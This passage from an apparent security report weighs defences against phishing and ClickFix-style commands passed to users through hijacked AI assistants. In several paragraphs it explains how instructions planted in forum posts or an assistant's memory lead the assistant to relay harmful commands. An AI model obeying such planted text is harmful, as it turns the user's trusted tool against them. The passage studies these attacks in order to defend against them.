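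Security software can also catch the command after it starts, but it is far from reliable. In early 2025, Microsoft saw users run ClickFix commands on thousands of devices a month, even though those devices had attack-detection software. Its researchers responded by collecting the commands and blocking the addresses they contacted, so that the malware never arrived. This works without any help from the user, but only once someone has discovered the address.

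### Advice for users

Ohio State University's *ClickFix* gives the usual advice, telling people not to copy and paste commands of any kind unless they normally do so as part of their job. This is better than telling people to look out for suspicious commands, because someone who can't read a command can still follow the rule. It would have protected the user in the repair example, but it would also have prevented an honest repair. It doesn't help programmers, because they normally paste commands as part of their job. The effect of a clear rule can also fade, as it did for the students in the app-store experiment.

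Users are also commonly advised to check through a separate route. If an assistant reports a problem with a bank account, the user can open the bank's site from a bookmark or call the number on their card. This makes sense because the attacker's text can't affect the bookmark or the card. The check takes a minute or two, and the user doesn't have to judge whether the message is genuine. Checking this way is less useful for the repair command, since few people know anyone who could tell them what a command does.

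Before running a command, the user could start a new chat and ask what the command does, leaving out the forum post and the earlier conversation. An assistant that doesn't see the attacker's text can't obey it. But planted instructions can survive in the assistant's memory, as they did in Greshake and colleagues' test, and if the assistant searches the web for the command, it may find the same poisoned post. A different assistant with web search turned off would be safer, though it could still make an honest mistake.

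No published experiment seems to have tested whether users of a hijacked assistant follow either piece of advice, or how much harm it prevents. The closest evidence is the hospital trial, where phishing training made little difference. Both habits also depend on the user deciding that something needs checking, and few people in HAT-Lab noticed anything wrong, whichever of its three warnings they saw. The advice is therefore more likely to work if users always follow it for a few kinds of request, such as anything involving a password, a payment or a command, than if they follow it only when an answer seems odd.

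### Blocking the act or making the user more careful

A defence that relies on the user's care weakens as the attacker keeps trying. Suppose a warning stops 90.9% of visits to phishing pages, as Firefox's did in 2013, and an attacker gets the same user to ten such pages. If each decision were independent, the chance that the user continues at least once would be:

1 − 0.909¹⁰ ≈ 0.61

If instead about one user in eleven always continued and the others never did, the figure would stay at 9%. Real people are somewhere in between. In the hospital trial, the share of employees who had clicked at least once kept growing, which suggests that many people are careless only occasionally.

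A passkey doesn't weaken like this. The hundredth fake portal fails for the same reason as the first. But the attacker can ask the user for something else, so the value of a block depends on how many other ways to attack remain. The table compares the defences on this point.

| Act | Defence | Does it depend on the user's judgement? | Cost to honest users | What gets through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
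| Clicking | Browser blocklist | Yes, where the user can continue | Very small, since false alarms are rare | New pages and misuse of genuine sites |
| Clicking | Isolated browsing | Not for malicious code, but yes for what the user types | Slower pages and some broken features | Data in the link, typed passwords |
| Disclosing | Passkey or security key | No, if other logins are off | Setup and replacing lost devices | Recovery codes, malware, approvals on genuine sites |
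| Disclosing | Password manager | Partly | Some genuine pages don't match | Passwords copied by hand |
| Disclosing | Separate page for secrets | Yes, the user has to check the address | One extra step | Imitation pages, requests in ordinary text |
| Running | Paste warning | Yes, except for known malware | Small | Other programs, users who paste anyway |
| Running | Application control | No | High for anyone who needs new software | Misuse of approved programs |
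| Running | Limited user rights | No | Help needed to install some programs | Theft of anything the user can read |

Current technology can stop users from disclosing a login more completely, and with less disruption, than it can stop them from clicking or running commands. Clicking is harder to block, but a click often does little damage until the user types or runs something. Commands are the worst case because they give the attacker the most access, and the defences that don't depend on judgement are most disruptive for people who use commands every day. An employer can lock down an accountant's computer with few complaints, but a programmer, who may hold the credentials for the company's systems, will mostly have to rely on being careful.
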